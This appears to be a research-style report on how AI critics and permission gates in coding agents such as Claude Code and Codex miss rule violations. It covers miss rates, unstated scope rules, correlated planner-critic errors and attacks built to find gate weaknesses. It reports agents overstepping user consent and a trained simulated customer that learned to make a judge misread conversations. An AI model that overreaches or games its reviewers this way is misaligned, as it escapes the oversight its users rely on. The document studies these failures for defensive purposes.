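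Many designers might show a critic the user's request but leave out a policy stored elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 300 responses by removing the constraints from the request that the judge read. Revising the responses using the judge's feedback lowered the share of satisfied constraints by 8 percentage points. In the trip example, a critic that hasn't been shown the company's three rules might suggest a cheaper, non-refundable hotel that breaks one of them.

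In another test, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the source. The judge found 90.8 percent of the errors, compared with 92.7 percent when it had the full source, and raised slightly more false alarms. A critic may therefore need only part of a long company policy, as in TrustAgent, but the search has to find the right part. A source from a different question increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the correct source reduced them to 7.5.

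A sample of good work can also mislead a critic. When judges checked news summaries against the original article, they wrongly flagged 31 percent of the correct sentences. Adding a second, correct summary for comparison raised that rate to 70 percent, apparently because the judges objected to anything the second summary left out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped. Many different trips can satisfy the same three rules, so a sample itinerary would probably also lead the critic to flag correct work.

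These experiments tested texts rather than agents' plans. Kumar and colleagues also tested 81 predictions they had derived from a theory of control systems, and only 32 met the standard set in advance. The measured effects are therefore better supported than the theory.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about agents in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested the action gates of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on routine computing jobs. In one, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of job tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit. The agent proposed deleting someone else's file, and the gate approved it.

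The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. For 132 of them, neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output contained the rule the action broke. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the scope, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the gates judge the same actions again.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
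|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The table doesn't show which product has the best gate, because each gate judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's miss rate rests on only 24 of them. A gate can't misapply a rule that the person writing the request left out, so the miss rates for the original requests don't measure only how well gates apply rules. The sentences that Yang and colleagues added came from the answer key, so the improved figures show what the gates can do when someone states the scope completely.

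Extra facts did little to help the gates until the gates also had the rule. Yang and colleagues ran a common checking procedure with nine models and found a miss rate of 58 percent for the original requests, 62 percent after adding tool outputs, and 59 percent after adding the owner and status of each target. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help if the gate has no rule about colleagues' files. With the scope stated, the miss rate was 9 percent without the extra facts, 2 percent with tool outputs, and 1 percent with the details of each target as well.

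Stronger models did not make up for the missing rules. A stronger checker from the same company missed slightly more violations in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage of checking, and the product treats a refusal as a block. False alarms in another set of tests rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

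Stating the scope also helped the agents. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an action outside the scope. A designer should therefore give the rules to both the planner and the critic.

Missing information can make a reviewer too strict or too lenient. The judges in Kumar's study often found fault with correct text, while the coding gates approved most of the actions that broke unstated rules. One likely reason is that the judges were told to look for errors, whereas the gates compared each action with a request that seemed to cover it.

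Some models fail to use evidence of permission even when it is in the prompt. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept an action the same and changed only the evidence of permission. For example, an employee could issue a refund while a manager's delegation was active, but not after the manager had withdrawn it. Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another, Nemotron, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. A developer can use pairs of cases like these to test whether a reviewer responds to permission or merely to how dangerous an action sounds.

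### A prompt for the passport email

Suppose step 4 of the trip plan reads: "Email the team's passport numbers to our trusted travel agency so that it can issue the tickets." The weakest review would be to ask the planner, in the same conversation, whether this step looks safe. The planner would be judging its own plan while it could still see its reason for the step, and it would have no definition of staff data.

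A better review starts a new conversation with the whole plan, so that the critic can also check the budget. For step 4, the prompt would contain the following:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| User's request | The original wording, including any approvals the user gave |
| Proposed step | Action: send an email. Recipient: the travel agency. Data: the team's passport numbers |
| Rule | Send no staff data outside the company. Passport numbers are staff data. Every address outside the company's email system counts as outside |
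| Facts looked up by a program | The agency's address is outside the company's email system |
| Task | For each step, name the rule and the fact behind the verdict. If a necessary fact is missing, answer "cannot tell" and say what it is |

The prompt leaves out "trusted" and the explanation about tickets. Based on what the prompt does include, the critic should reject the step. If the company changed its rule to allow sending passport numbers to agencies on an approved list, and the program found this agency on the list, the critic should approve the same step. If the prompt contained the new rule but not the list, the critic should answer "cannot tell", and the software should hold the plan until someone supplies the list.

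A request to "book the trip through an agency" would not settle whether the agent may send the agency passport numbers, because it doesn't mention them. Anthropic applies a similar standard in Claude Code, where a classifier by default blocks messages that pass sensitive details to other people unless the user's own message authorised sharing those details with that recipient. Anthropic also lets a company describe where its sensitive data is and who may receive it, so that the classifier doesn't have to infer this.

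The reviewer should get the rules from a stored policy each time, not from the planner's conversation. Agents shorten long conversations to save space, and Anthropic warns that this can remove the message in which a user set a limit.

Results from Kumar and colleagues give some support for asking the reviewer to state the rule and the fact behind each verdict. When they required the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many errors. However, software can fail to read longer answers. When Jing and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to list requirements, findings and evidence along with its verdict, the software could not read 117 to 124 of its 160 replies and blocked all those actions. Requiring a fixed format made every reply readable, although some verdicts were still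 wrong.

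## How many violations reviewers miss

Even with a well-written prompt, a reviewer will approve some plans and actions that break a rule. The share it misses depends heavily on the test. Published miss rates for the action gate in Claude Code's auto mode range from 5.7 to 81 percent. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the highest rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using deliberately ambiguous requests.

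| Test of Claude Code's action gate, 2026 | Violating actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 actions outside the scope of ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Anthropic, August | Synthetic attacks designed to find weaknesses | 7% |
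| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | 24 actions outside the scope of the same ambiguous requests | 54% |

The product changed over those months, but Anthropic's two March figures are for the same version, and one is three times the other. A miss rate depends on how readily the reviewer blocks, where the violations came from and who decided they were violations.

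### How readily the reviewer blocks

Claude Code's gate has two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before answering. Anthropic published the error rates with and without the second stage.

| | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) | False alarms in ordinary use (10,000 actions) |
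|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 5.7% | 0.4% |

An overreaching action goes beyond what the user allowed, though the agent takes it to help the user. The first stage misses 6.6 percent of these actions, and the two stages together miss 17 percent. The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage flags, so it can release an action but can't catch one that the first stage missed. If x is the share of flagged overreaching actions that it releases, then 0.066 + 0.934x = 0.17, so it releases about 11 percent of them. It also releases about 95 percent of the harmless actions it receives.

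Whether that is a good trade depends on how common overreach is. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, and 10 of them overreach. On average, the first stage alone would miss 0.7 of the 10 and block 849 harmless actions, while the two stages together would miss 1.7 and block 40. Using the first stage alone would therefore stop one more overreaching action but block about 800 more harmless ones.

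Models also differ in how readily they block. When Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions by a common procedure, the models missed between 29 and 87 percent of violations across ten settings. The setting that best separated permitted from forbidden actions still missed 29 percent of the violations and blocked 30 percent of the permitted actions. The format of the answer also affects what a model blocks. When Jing and colleagues forced a model to answer in a fixed structure, it usually began to approve some legitimate requests it had refused before and to refuse others it had approved.

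Some of the variation in miss rates is due to chance. Yang and colleagues sent the same 24 forbidden actions through Claude Code's default checker three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them (54, 42 and 67 percent).

### From the miss rate to the violations that remain

Someone who relies on a reviewer needs to know how many of the approved plans still break a rule. The answer depends on the miss rate, m, and on two other quantities:

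- p is the base rate, the share of all plans that break a rule before review
- a is the false alarm rate, the share of compliant plans that the reviewer rejects

The reviewer wrongly approves a share pm of all plans and correctly approves a share (1 − p)(1 − a). The share of approved plans that still break a rule is therefore

R = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose the travel agent writes 1,000 trip plans, of which 100 break a rule, and a critic has a miss rate of 20 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The critic approves 20 of the 100 violating plans and 855 of the 900 compliant ones, so R is 20/875, or 2.3 percent. If only 10 of the 1,000 plans broke a rule, the same critic would leave violations in about 0.2 percent of the approved plans.

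R is a share of approved plans, so it can rise even when no more violations get through. If the critic's false alarm rate were 50 percent, it would still approve 20 violating plans but only 450 compliant ones, and R would be 20/470, or 4.3 percent.

Rearranging the formula shows what the review itself contributes:

R / (1 − R) = [p / (1 − p)] × [m / (1 − a)]

The left side is the odds that an approved plan breaks a rule, and the first factor on the right is those odds before review. Review multiplies the odds by m / (1 − a), which is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, for the travel critic. For a reviewer that approves 70 percent of both violating and compliant plans, the factor is 1. It rejects 30 percent of plans, but those it approves are as likely to break a rule as plans chosen at random.

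The next table shows the percentage of approved actions that would still be violations, calculated by applying the formula to three pairs of error rates for Claude Code's gate. The last row uses the miss rate of 70.3 percent and the false alarm rate of 31.9 percent that Ji and colleagues measured on the actions the classifier examined.

| Error rates used | 1% violate before review | 5% violate before review | 25% violate before review |
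|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 0.07 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Both stages | 0.17 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Stress test | 1.0 | 5.2 | 25.6 |

Base rates vary as much as miss rates do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents harmless jobs that left room for overreach. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that held both rubbish and the only copy of some passwords. With no gate, three of the agents overreached in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the model. The fourth, OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overreached in 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

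The wording of the request strongly affected those rates. In matched tasks, Claude Code never overreached when the request spelled out what the user consented to, but overreached in 17.1 percent of runs when Qu and colleagues deleted that passage. Yang and colleagues found that at most 3 percent of requests led to a forbidden proposal when the user named the exact item to delete or restart, compared with 31 percent for two products and 75 percent for Codex when the user gave only a broad description.

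All these tasks were designed to tempt the agent, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. The formula also treats m as fixed when p changes, which may not be true. For example, stating the rules more fully lowers both. A better planner could instead raise m if it stopped making obvious mistakes and left mainly subtle ones for the reviewer.

### Real and synthetic violations

Anthropic's 17 percent corresponds to about 9 of 52 actions. Even if those 52 were a random sample of overreaching actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample wasn't random, because Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and a gate may well miss the same kinds of action that people do.

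In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a command that would delete something or overwrite a project's shared history, but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to have that history overwritten. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried changing the prompt to fix the problem but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

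A critic reviewing the trip plan could make this mistake with the third rule. If the manager agreed last week to one non-refundable hotel, the critic might treat that as consent to another.

The gate's miss rate on the synthetic data leaks was only a third of its miss rate on the real overreaching actions, even though many of the leaks were disguised. The leaks were probably easier to judge because whether they were violations depended less on what the user had consented to. For example, sending a file of passwords to an unknown website is a violation under almost any reading of the user's request.

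Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Auto-review, OpenAI's action gate for Codex, denied 90.3 percent of a set of synthetic overreaching actions and so missed 9.7 percent. This miss rate can't safely be compared with Anthropic's 17 percent, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

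Auto-review also approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Its false alarm rate was therefore 0.9 percent, assuming the users were right to approve every request. But if some users approved requests without reading them, the 99.1 percent could include violations that Auto-review missed and the test counted as successes.

Both companies' figures apply only to actions that reach the reviewer. In a typical snapshot of Codex at OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer. The rest stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can access, and ran without review.

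A reviewer can also get better at catching attacks its developers have seen without getting better at catching new ones. To test for this, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic updated the gate. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In that set, the updated gate caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. The updated gate missed 7 percent of attacks across both sets, but Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

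### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied how directly the user asked, how many items the request covered and how much damage a mistake could do. An answer key listed the items the agent was allowed to change. Items it had to leave alone had similar names or belonged to the same project.

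Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the jobs in an isolated environment with auto mode on. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected at least one forbidden item. The gate let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81 percent.

Two differences from Anthropic's test explain much of the gap. The cases were harder, because permitted and forbidden items looked alike. The gate also exempts some kinds of routine change from review, and 93 of the 253 actions were exempt. The classifier never examined them, so all 51 violations among them count as misses. On the 160 actions it did examine, the miss rate was 70.3 percent. Ji and colleagues say that neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent.

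One type of job, deleting stored files, also had a large influence on the result. It produced 84 of the 142 violations, and the gate missed 78 of them, or 93 percent. For the other three jobs together, the gate missed 37 of 58, or 64 percent.

The false alarms make the result worse than the miss rate alone suggests. The classifier blocked 31.9 percent of the permitted actions it examined, so it approved about 68 percent of permitted actions and 70 percent of forbidden ones. By the formula, a classifier with those rates is almost no help. The same was true when Yang and colleagues reran the 128 requests in late 2026 with newer versions of Claude Code and two other products. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the two studies.

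| Action gate | Violations among all actions examined | Violations among approved actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, April | 57% (91 of 160) | 58% (64 of 111) |
| Claude Code, November | 32% (24 of 76) | 28% (13 of 46) |
| Codex, November | 42% (84 of 200) | 43% (78 of 182) |
| Qwen Code, November | 42% (35 of 84) | 45% (28 of 62) |

In the November runs, none of the gates blocked forbidden actions at a significantly different rate from permitted ones. The samples were small, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

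Claude Code's gate blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but it was not more accurate. In the April test, half the requests concerned low-impact systems and half high-impact ones, such as services that customers were using. The miss rate was 88.1 percent for low-impact systems and 74.7 percent for high-impact ones, while the false alarm rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent. Agents completed 32.8 percent of the jobs without touching a forbidden item when auto mode was on, compared with 29.7 percent when nothing checked their actions.

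These results show how the gates behave near the limits of what a user has allowed, so they don't show that the gates are useless in ordinary work, where most actions are clearly harmless and some violations are obvious.

### Who decides what counts as a violation

Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as objective because it applies the limits in each request mechanically. Claude Opus compared each action with the key, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would change the miss rate only from 81.0 to 79.6 percent.

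The key is more open to dispute than the labelling. In a quarter of the requests, the user asked the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", but the key still allowed changes only to the user's own jobs. Yang and colleagues found, in this same set of requests, that 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke rules that nobody had stated. Much of the miss rate may therefore come from disagreement about what the user had allowed.

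The stricter labels are defensible. A careful colleague who received a vague request to delete old files would check before deleting someone else's, and a user might reasonably expect the same of an agent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a similar standard, instructing a model to grade a coding agent's actions against what a reasonable user would think they had authorised and to consider whether the result would surprise that user. Under that standard, an action can be a violation even if no written rule forbids it, but plan review has the narrower task of enforcing stated rules.

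The choice of which violations to count can change a score just as much. Auto-review denied 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections when Trębacz and colleagues counted three kinds of attack: running the attacker's code, revealing secrets and uploading data. When they included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2 percent. They say Auto-review let most of the additional cases through because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, many of those cases were correct approvals mislabeled as violations, which a reader can't tell from either figure alone.

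People can label only the violations they notice. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a test of a code-review model. The test contains only faults that people had already found, so it can't show how many faults both the people and the model missed. If the model reports something new, someone has to check whether it is a real fault.

### Judging conversations against a written policy

Gates mostly have to infer what a user wanted, but two other studies gave language models a written policy and asked whether an agent had followed it. Unlike the critics tested on Pre-Exec Bench, which judged plans, these models judged finished conversations, so they could see what the agent had said and done.

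In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) created 318 customer-service conversations with known violations. They started with guidelines from real companies and had language models write more. To produce a violation, they secretly changed some of an agent's instructions and let it follow the altered version. A judge received the original guidelines and, for every turn, had to name the rule that applied and say whether the agent had broken it.

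The table shows the percentage of violating turns that six judges failed to flag.

| Judge | Healthcare | Insurance | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 45 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 68 | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on airline conversations | 11 | 13 | 11 |

Training made a small model better than GPT-5 at finding violations, including in two industries it had not trained on. But the training conversations came from the same process as the test, so the model may have learned to recognise how that process produces violations. The test is also harder than a random sample of violations, because the team searched for altered instructions whose effects another model had missed.

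Judges often got at least one turn of a conversation wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result in any industry, judging every turn correctly in 57 percent of healthcare conversations. GPT-5 did so in 28 percent. The conversations averaged about 17 turns, so small error rates add up. A judge that was right on 93 percent of turns, with independent errors, would get all 17 right only 29 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a critic that must judge every step of a long plan.

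The researchers read 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed. In 70.3 percent, it had matched the agent's behaviour to the wrong rule, often one from a different phase of the procedure. The behaviour was acceptable under that rule, so GPT-5 flagged no violation. In another 16 percent, it accepted an action that resembled the required one but wasn't equivalent, such as when the agent kept helping a customer it should have transferred to a person. In most of the remaining cases, it overlooked evidence that a required step was missing.

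GPT-5 also tended to report violations on turns where the agent had followed the rules. It sometimes required exact wording when the guideline allowed a paraphrase, or required steps to happen in an order that the guideline didn't specify. Telling it to be stricter in general would probably make these errors more common, and it wouldn't help GPT-5 find the right rule.

A critic could also match a step in a plan to the wrong rule. For example, it might treat "pay for the hotel" as a budget matter, add up the prices and approve the step without checking whether the booking is refundable. Asking for a separate verdict on each of the three rules would make that omission less likely.

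A judge can also err heavily in the other direction. In *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a trained model posed as an airline customer and tried to lead a booking agent into breaking 20 policies. Programs checked most of the policies, but a language model judged four that seemed to need interpretation, such as whether the agent had asked for confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers then labelled 208 of these cases and disagreed on only one.

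| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge missed only 4 of the 42 violations that people found in the 207 agreed cases, or 9.5 percent, but it raised false alarms on 73 percent of the compliant cases. Overall, it flagged 77 percent of the cases, while people found violations in 20 percent. It was wrong every time it flagged a missing confirmation. An earlier check had not revealed the problem because it tested only whether the judge gave the same label on repeated calls, which it did more than 90 percent of the time.

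By the formula, this judge would still be somewhat useful as a filter, since it would cut the share of violations from 20 percent before review to 8 percent (4 of 48) among the cases it passed. The gates in the stress test blocked far fewer compliant cases but barely reduced the share of violations.

The judge's errors caused more harm when its reports were used as training rewards. Mishra and colleagues rewarded the simulated customer partly for violations that the judge reported. Under one training method, the number of reported confirmation failures rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked the agent's tool calls confirmed none of these failures. The simulated customer had learned to produce conversations that the judge misread.

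## Violations that planner and critic both miss

A critic's miss rate measured on one set of violations may not hold for the violations a particular planner commits. The measured and actual rates differ most when the planner and critic tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the trip planner writes 1,000 plans, of which 100 break a rule. In tests on other violating plans, the critic missed 10 percent. At that rate, it would approve 10 of the planner's 100 violating plans, or 1 percent of all plans. Multiplying the two rates like this assumes that the planner's and critic's errors are independent, so the critic must be no worse at spotting this planner's violations than at spotting violations in general.

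Now suppose that half of the 100 violations come from one misreading. The planner takes the $4,000 budget to cover only flights and hotels, so it adds a van that pushes the total over the limit. The critic usually reads the budget the same way, so it misses 90 percent of these 50 violations, or 45, and 10 percent of the other 50, or 5. The 50 violations that get through are 5 percent of all plans, five times what the developer expected. The critic misses half of this planner's violations, but a test with few misread budgets would not show that.

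### A formula for shared errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. It also works for a planner and a critic, provided that both error rates refer to the same tasks:

F = pm + ρ √(p(1 − p)) √(m(1 − m))

- F is the share of tasks on which a violation gets past both models
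- p is the share of tasks on which the planner breaks a rule
- m is the share of tasks on which the critic would miss such a violation
- ρ is the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same tasks

The first term is the value of F if the errors are independent, and the second adds the overlap. If p and m are both 0.1, then F = 0.01 + 0.09ρ. In the case of the misread budget, F is 5 percent, so ρ is about 0.44. If ρ were 1, the critic would miss every violation, and F would be 10 percent, the same as with no critic.

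F, the share of tasks on which the planner breaks a rule and the critic misses it, can't exceed the smaller of the planner's error rate, p, and the critic's, m. A critic that would miss violations on only 1 percent of tasks therefore lets through violations in at most 1 percent of plans, however similar it is to the planner. Within that limit, F can vary widely depending on how often the two err on the same tasks. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, F is 0.5 percent if the errors are independent and 5 percent if they overlap as much as possible.

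### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two multiple-choice leaderboards. Among the 71 models compared on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. Among the 349 models compared on the other, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

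Pairs of models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

The 60 percent figure describes only the questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both were wrong, so it is not a value for ρ.

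Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all questions. It takes the observed agreement between two models, c, and corrects for e, the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Two models that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82 percent of them (0.9² + 0.1²) if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91 percent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. When two models have the same error rate on such questions, κ equals ρ.

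Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers to difficult questions without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the small Qwen model 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

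Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A stronger critic can therefore help less than its lower error rate suggests. If the planner breaks a rule on 10 percent of tasks, a critic with m = 0.10 and ρ = 0.30 lets through a rule-breaking plan on 3.7 percent of tasks. A critic with m = 0.05 and ρ = 0.50 does so on 3.8 percent.

A critic built differently from the planner can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning, applied grading criteria to material such as essays and chatbot replies. The researchers took 84 of the errors in which Jev was most confident and checked how three ordinary language models had judged the same items. The language models gave Jev's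 wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96 percent), compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

Some of these may not be real errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had graded, 62 were on items where the graders disagreed.

The correlation was even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events. This figure overstates how similarly the models reason, because all cautious forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

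Spiro suggests that models from different companies share errors because they are trained on much of the same web text and receive similar training from human feedback. Some models are also trained on other models' outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the released training code for their second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples. Tri-Guard, which was trained on GPT-5.4's verdicts, could likewise share misreadings with a planner from OpenAI.

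### Evidence from agents' plans

Most of this evidence comes from question-answering and grading tasks. Few studies have directly measured how often a planner and a critic miss the same violation in an agent's plan. The correlations could be higher in plan review, since Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work than when both judge the same fixed claims.

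The most direct result comes from *PlanFlip* (2026), which studied deliberately corrupted plans. Critics built on the planner's own model approved plans that judges from two other model families rated as straying from the user's goal. Corrupting a plan on purpose is different from misreading a rule by mistake, so the result doesn't show how often planner and critic miss the same violations in ordinary use.

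In the household-task study by Hariharan and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini, working with DeepSeek-R1 as the editing model, caught the most faults of any judge, at 90 percent. People had made those faults, so the study couldn't measure whether a judge overlooks the mistakes of the model it works with. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested six judges on planned actions with inserted errors, but its samples of a model's own errors were too small to settle how well the results carry over to such errors.

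*Gym-Anything* (2026) compares two models' audits of five tasks that an agent had prepared for a data-analysis program. The models had the same instructions, and one of them had built the tasks. Both found the main fault, which was that three tasks described data as already loaded when nothing loaded it. The other model also found a file in the wrong folder, two mismatched software versions, and a component from an unofficial source. This is a single example, and a second audit by the original model might have found some of the same problems.

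### Inserted faults and the planner's own mistakes

Developers often test critics on faults they inserted themselves, because they know where each one is. These tests tend to overstate how well a critic will catch the planner's own mistakes, for three reasons.

- Whoever inserts the fault knows the rule and breaks it on purpose. The planner's misreading plays no part, so the test leaves out the overlap that ρ measures.
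- An inserted fault often clashes with the rest of the plan. When a planner misreads the budget, by contrast, it writes every step to fit that reading.
- A violation left in a finished plan has often survived the planner's own checks, while an inserted fault has not.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compares how often AI reviewers miss real and inserted bugs in code that describes hardware. Each of 42 designs had one version with a real bug from an AI code generator and another with a small inserted bug. Twelve models reviewed both versions. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6 percent) and the inserted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8 percent). Mahmud suggests that an inserted bug, such as a swapped operator, changes one visible symbol, while a real bug sits in code that the generator wrote to look right. The real bugs came from Qwen models and none of the reviewers was a Qwen model, so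 the gap can appear even when the generator and reviewer come from different developers.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) found a larger gap when the same model handled the cases and judged them. The study covers finished runs at a simulated customer-support desk, not plans. A program inserted one error into each correct run, such as skipping an eligibility check before a refund or ending the run too early. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, flagged 44 of 50 inserted early stops. The same model then handled 60 cases itself. A rule-checking program found faults in 13 of them, all early stops, and the judge flagged only 6 of those 13.

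All seven cases that the judge passed ended with a reply that sounded as if the customer's problem had been solved, while none of the inserted early stops ended that way. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the result doesn't show whether the judge missed these faults because it had the same weakness as the agent or because any judge would have found them hard to detect.

Tests with inserted faults can also overstate how well a judge detects them. In one of Mohammadi's setups, the judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the runs with four types of fault, although it could not have detected those faults because none of them changed the reply. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often, because something in the reply looked suspicious with or without the fault. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share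 of correct originals that a judge flags from the share of faulty copies that it flags. For these four types of fault, the difference was zero.

Training a model on inserted errors may not teach it to correct its own mistakes, even when the inserted errors are realistic. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the inserted errors covered nearly all the mistakes the models made naturally in multiplication, but the models trained on them did not learn to correct themselves.

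A developer can avoid the problem by testing the critic on the planner's own violations. The developer collects plans from ordinary use, has people label all of them, including those the critic approved, and counts the violations the critic missed. In the trip example, 500 plans would contain about 50 violations, and the critic would have approved about 25 of them. The developer would then find the true miss rate of 50 percent without estimating ρ.

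People who label violations miss some too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that omissions were the hardest errors for both human readers and model verifiers to detect, and suggests that this is because a reader has to notice something that isn't there. The original trip plan has no step to look up the hotel's cancellation terms, and the planner, critic and labeller could all overlook that omission.

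### Using another developer's model

The obvious remedy is to pair the planner with a critic from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open models from five families to test how much this helps. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and they read the judgments from the models' internal activity.

The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted differed much less, proportionally, at 9.8 percent for same-family pairs and 8.9 percent for mixed pairs. With another method of reading the judgments, the share was slightly higher for mixed pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

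The formula shows why. In the table, the planner breaks a rule on 10 percent of tasks, and the critics have the two correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured. The error rates are made up for illustration.

| Critic | Tasks on which it would miss a violation | ρ | Violations that get through, as a share of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the planner | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
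| Different family, less accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

A critic from a different model family than the planner helps if it is as accurate as one from the same family, but choosing a less accurate critic for variety can make the review worse.

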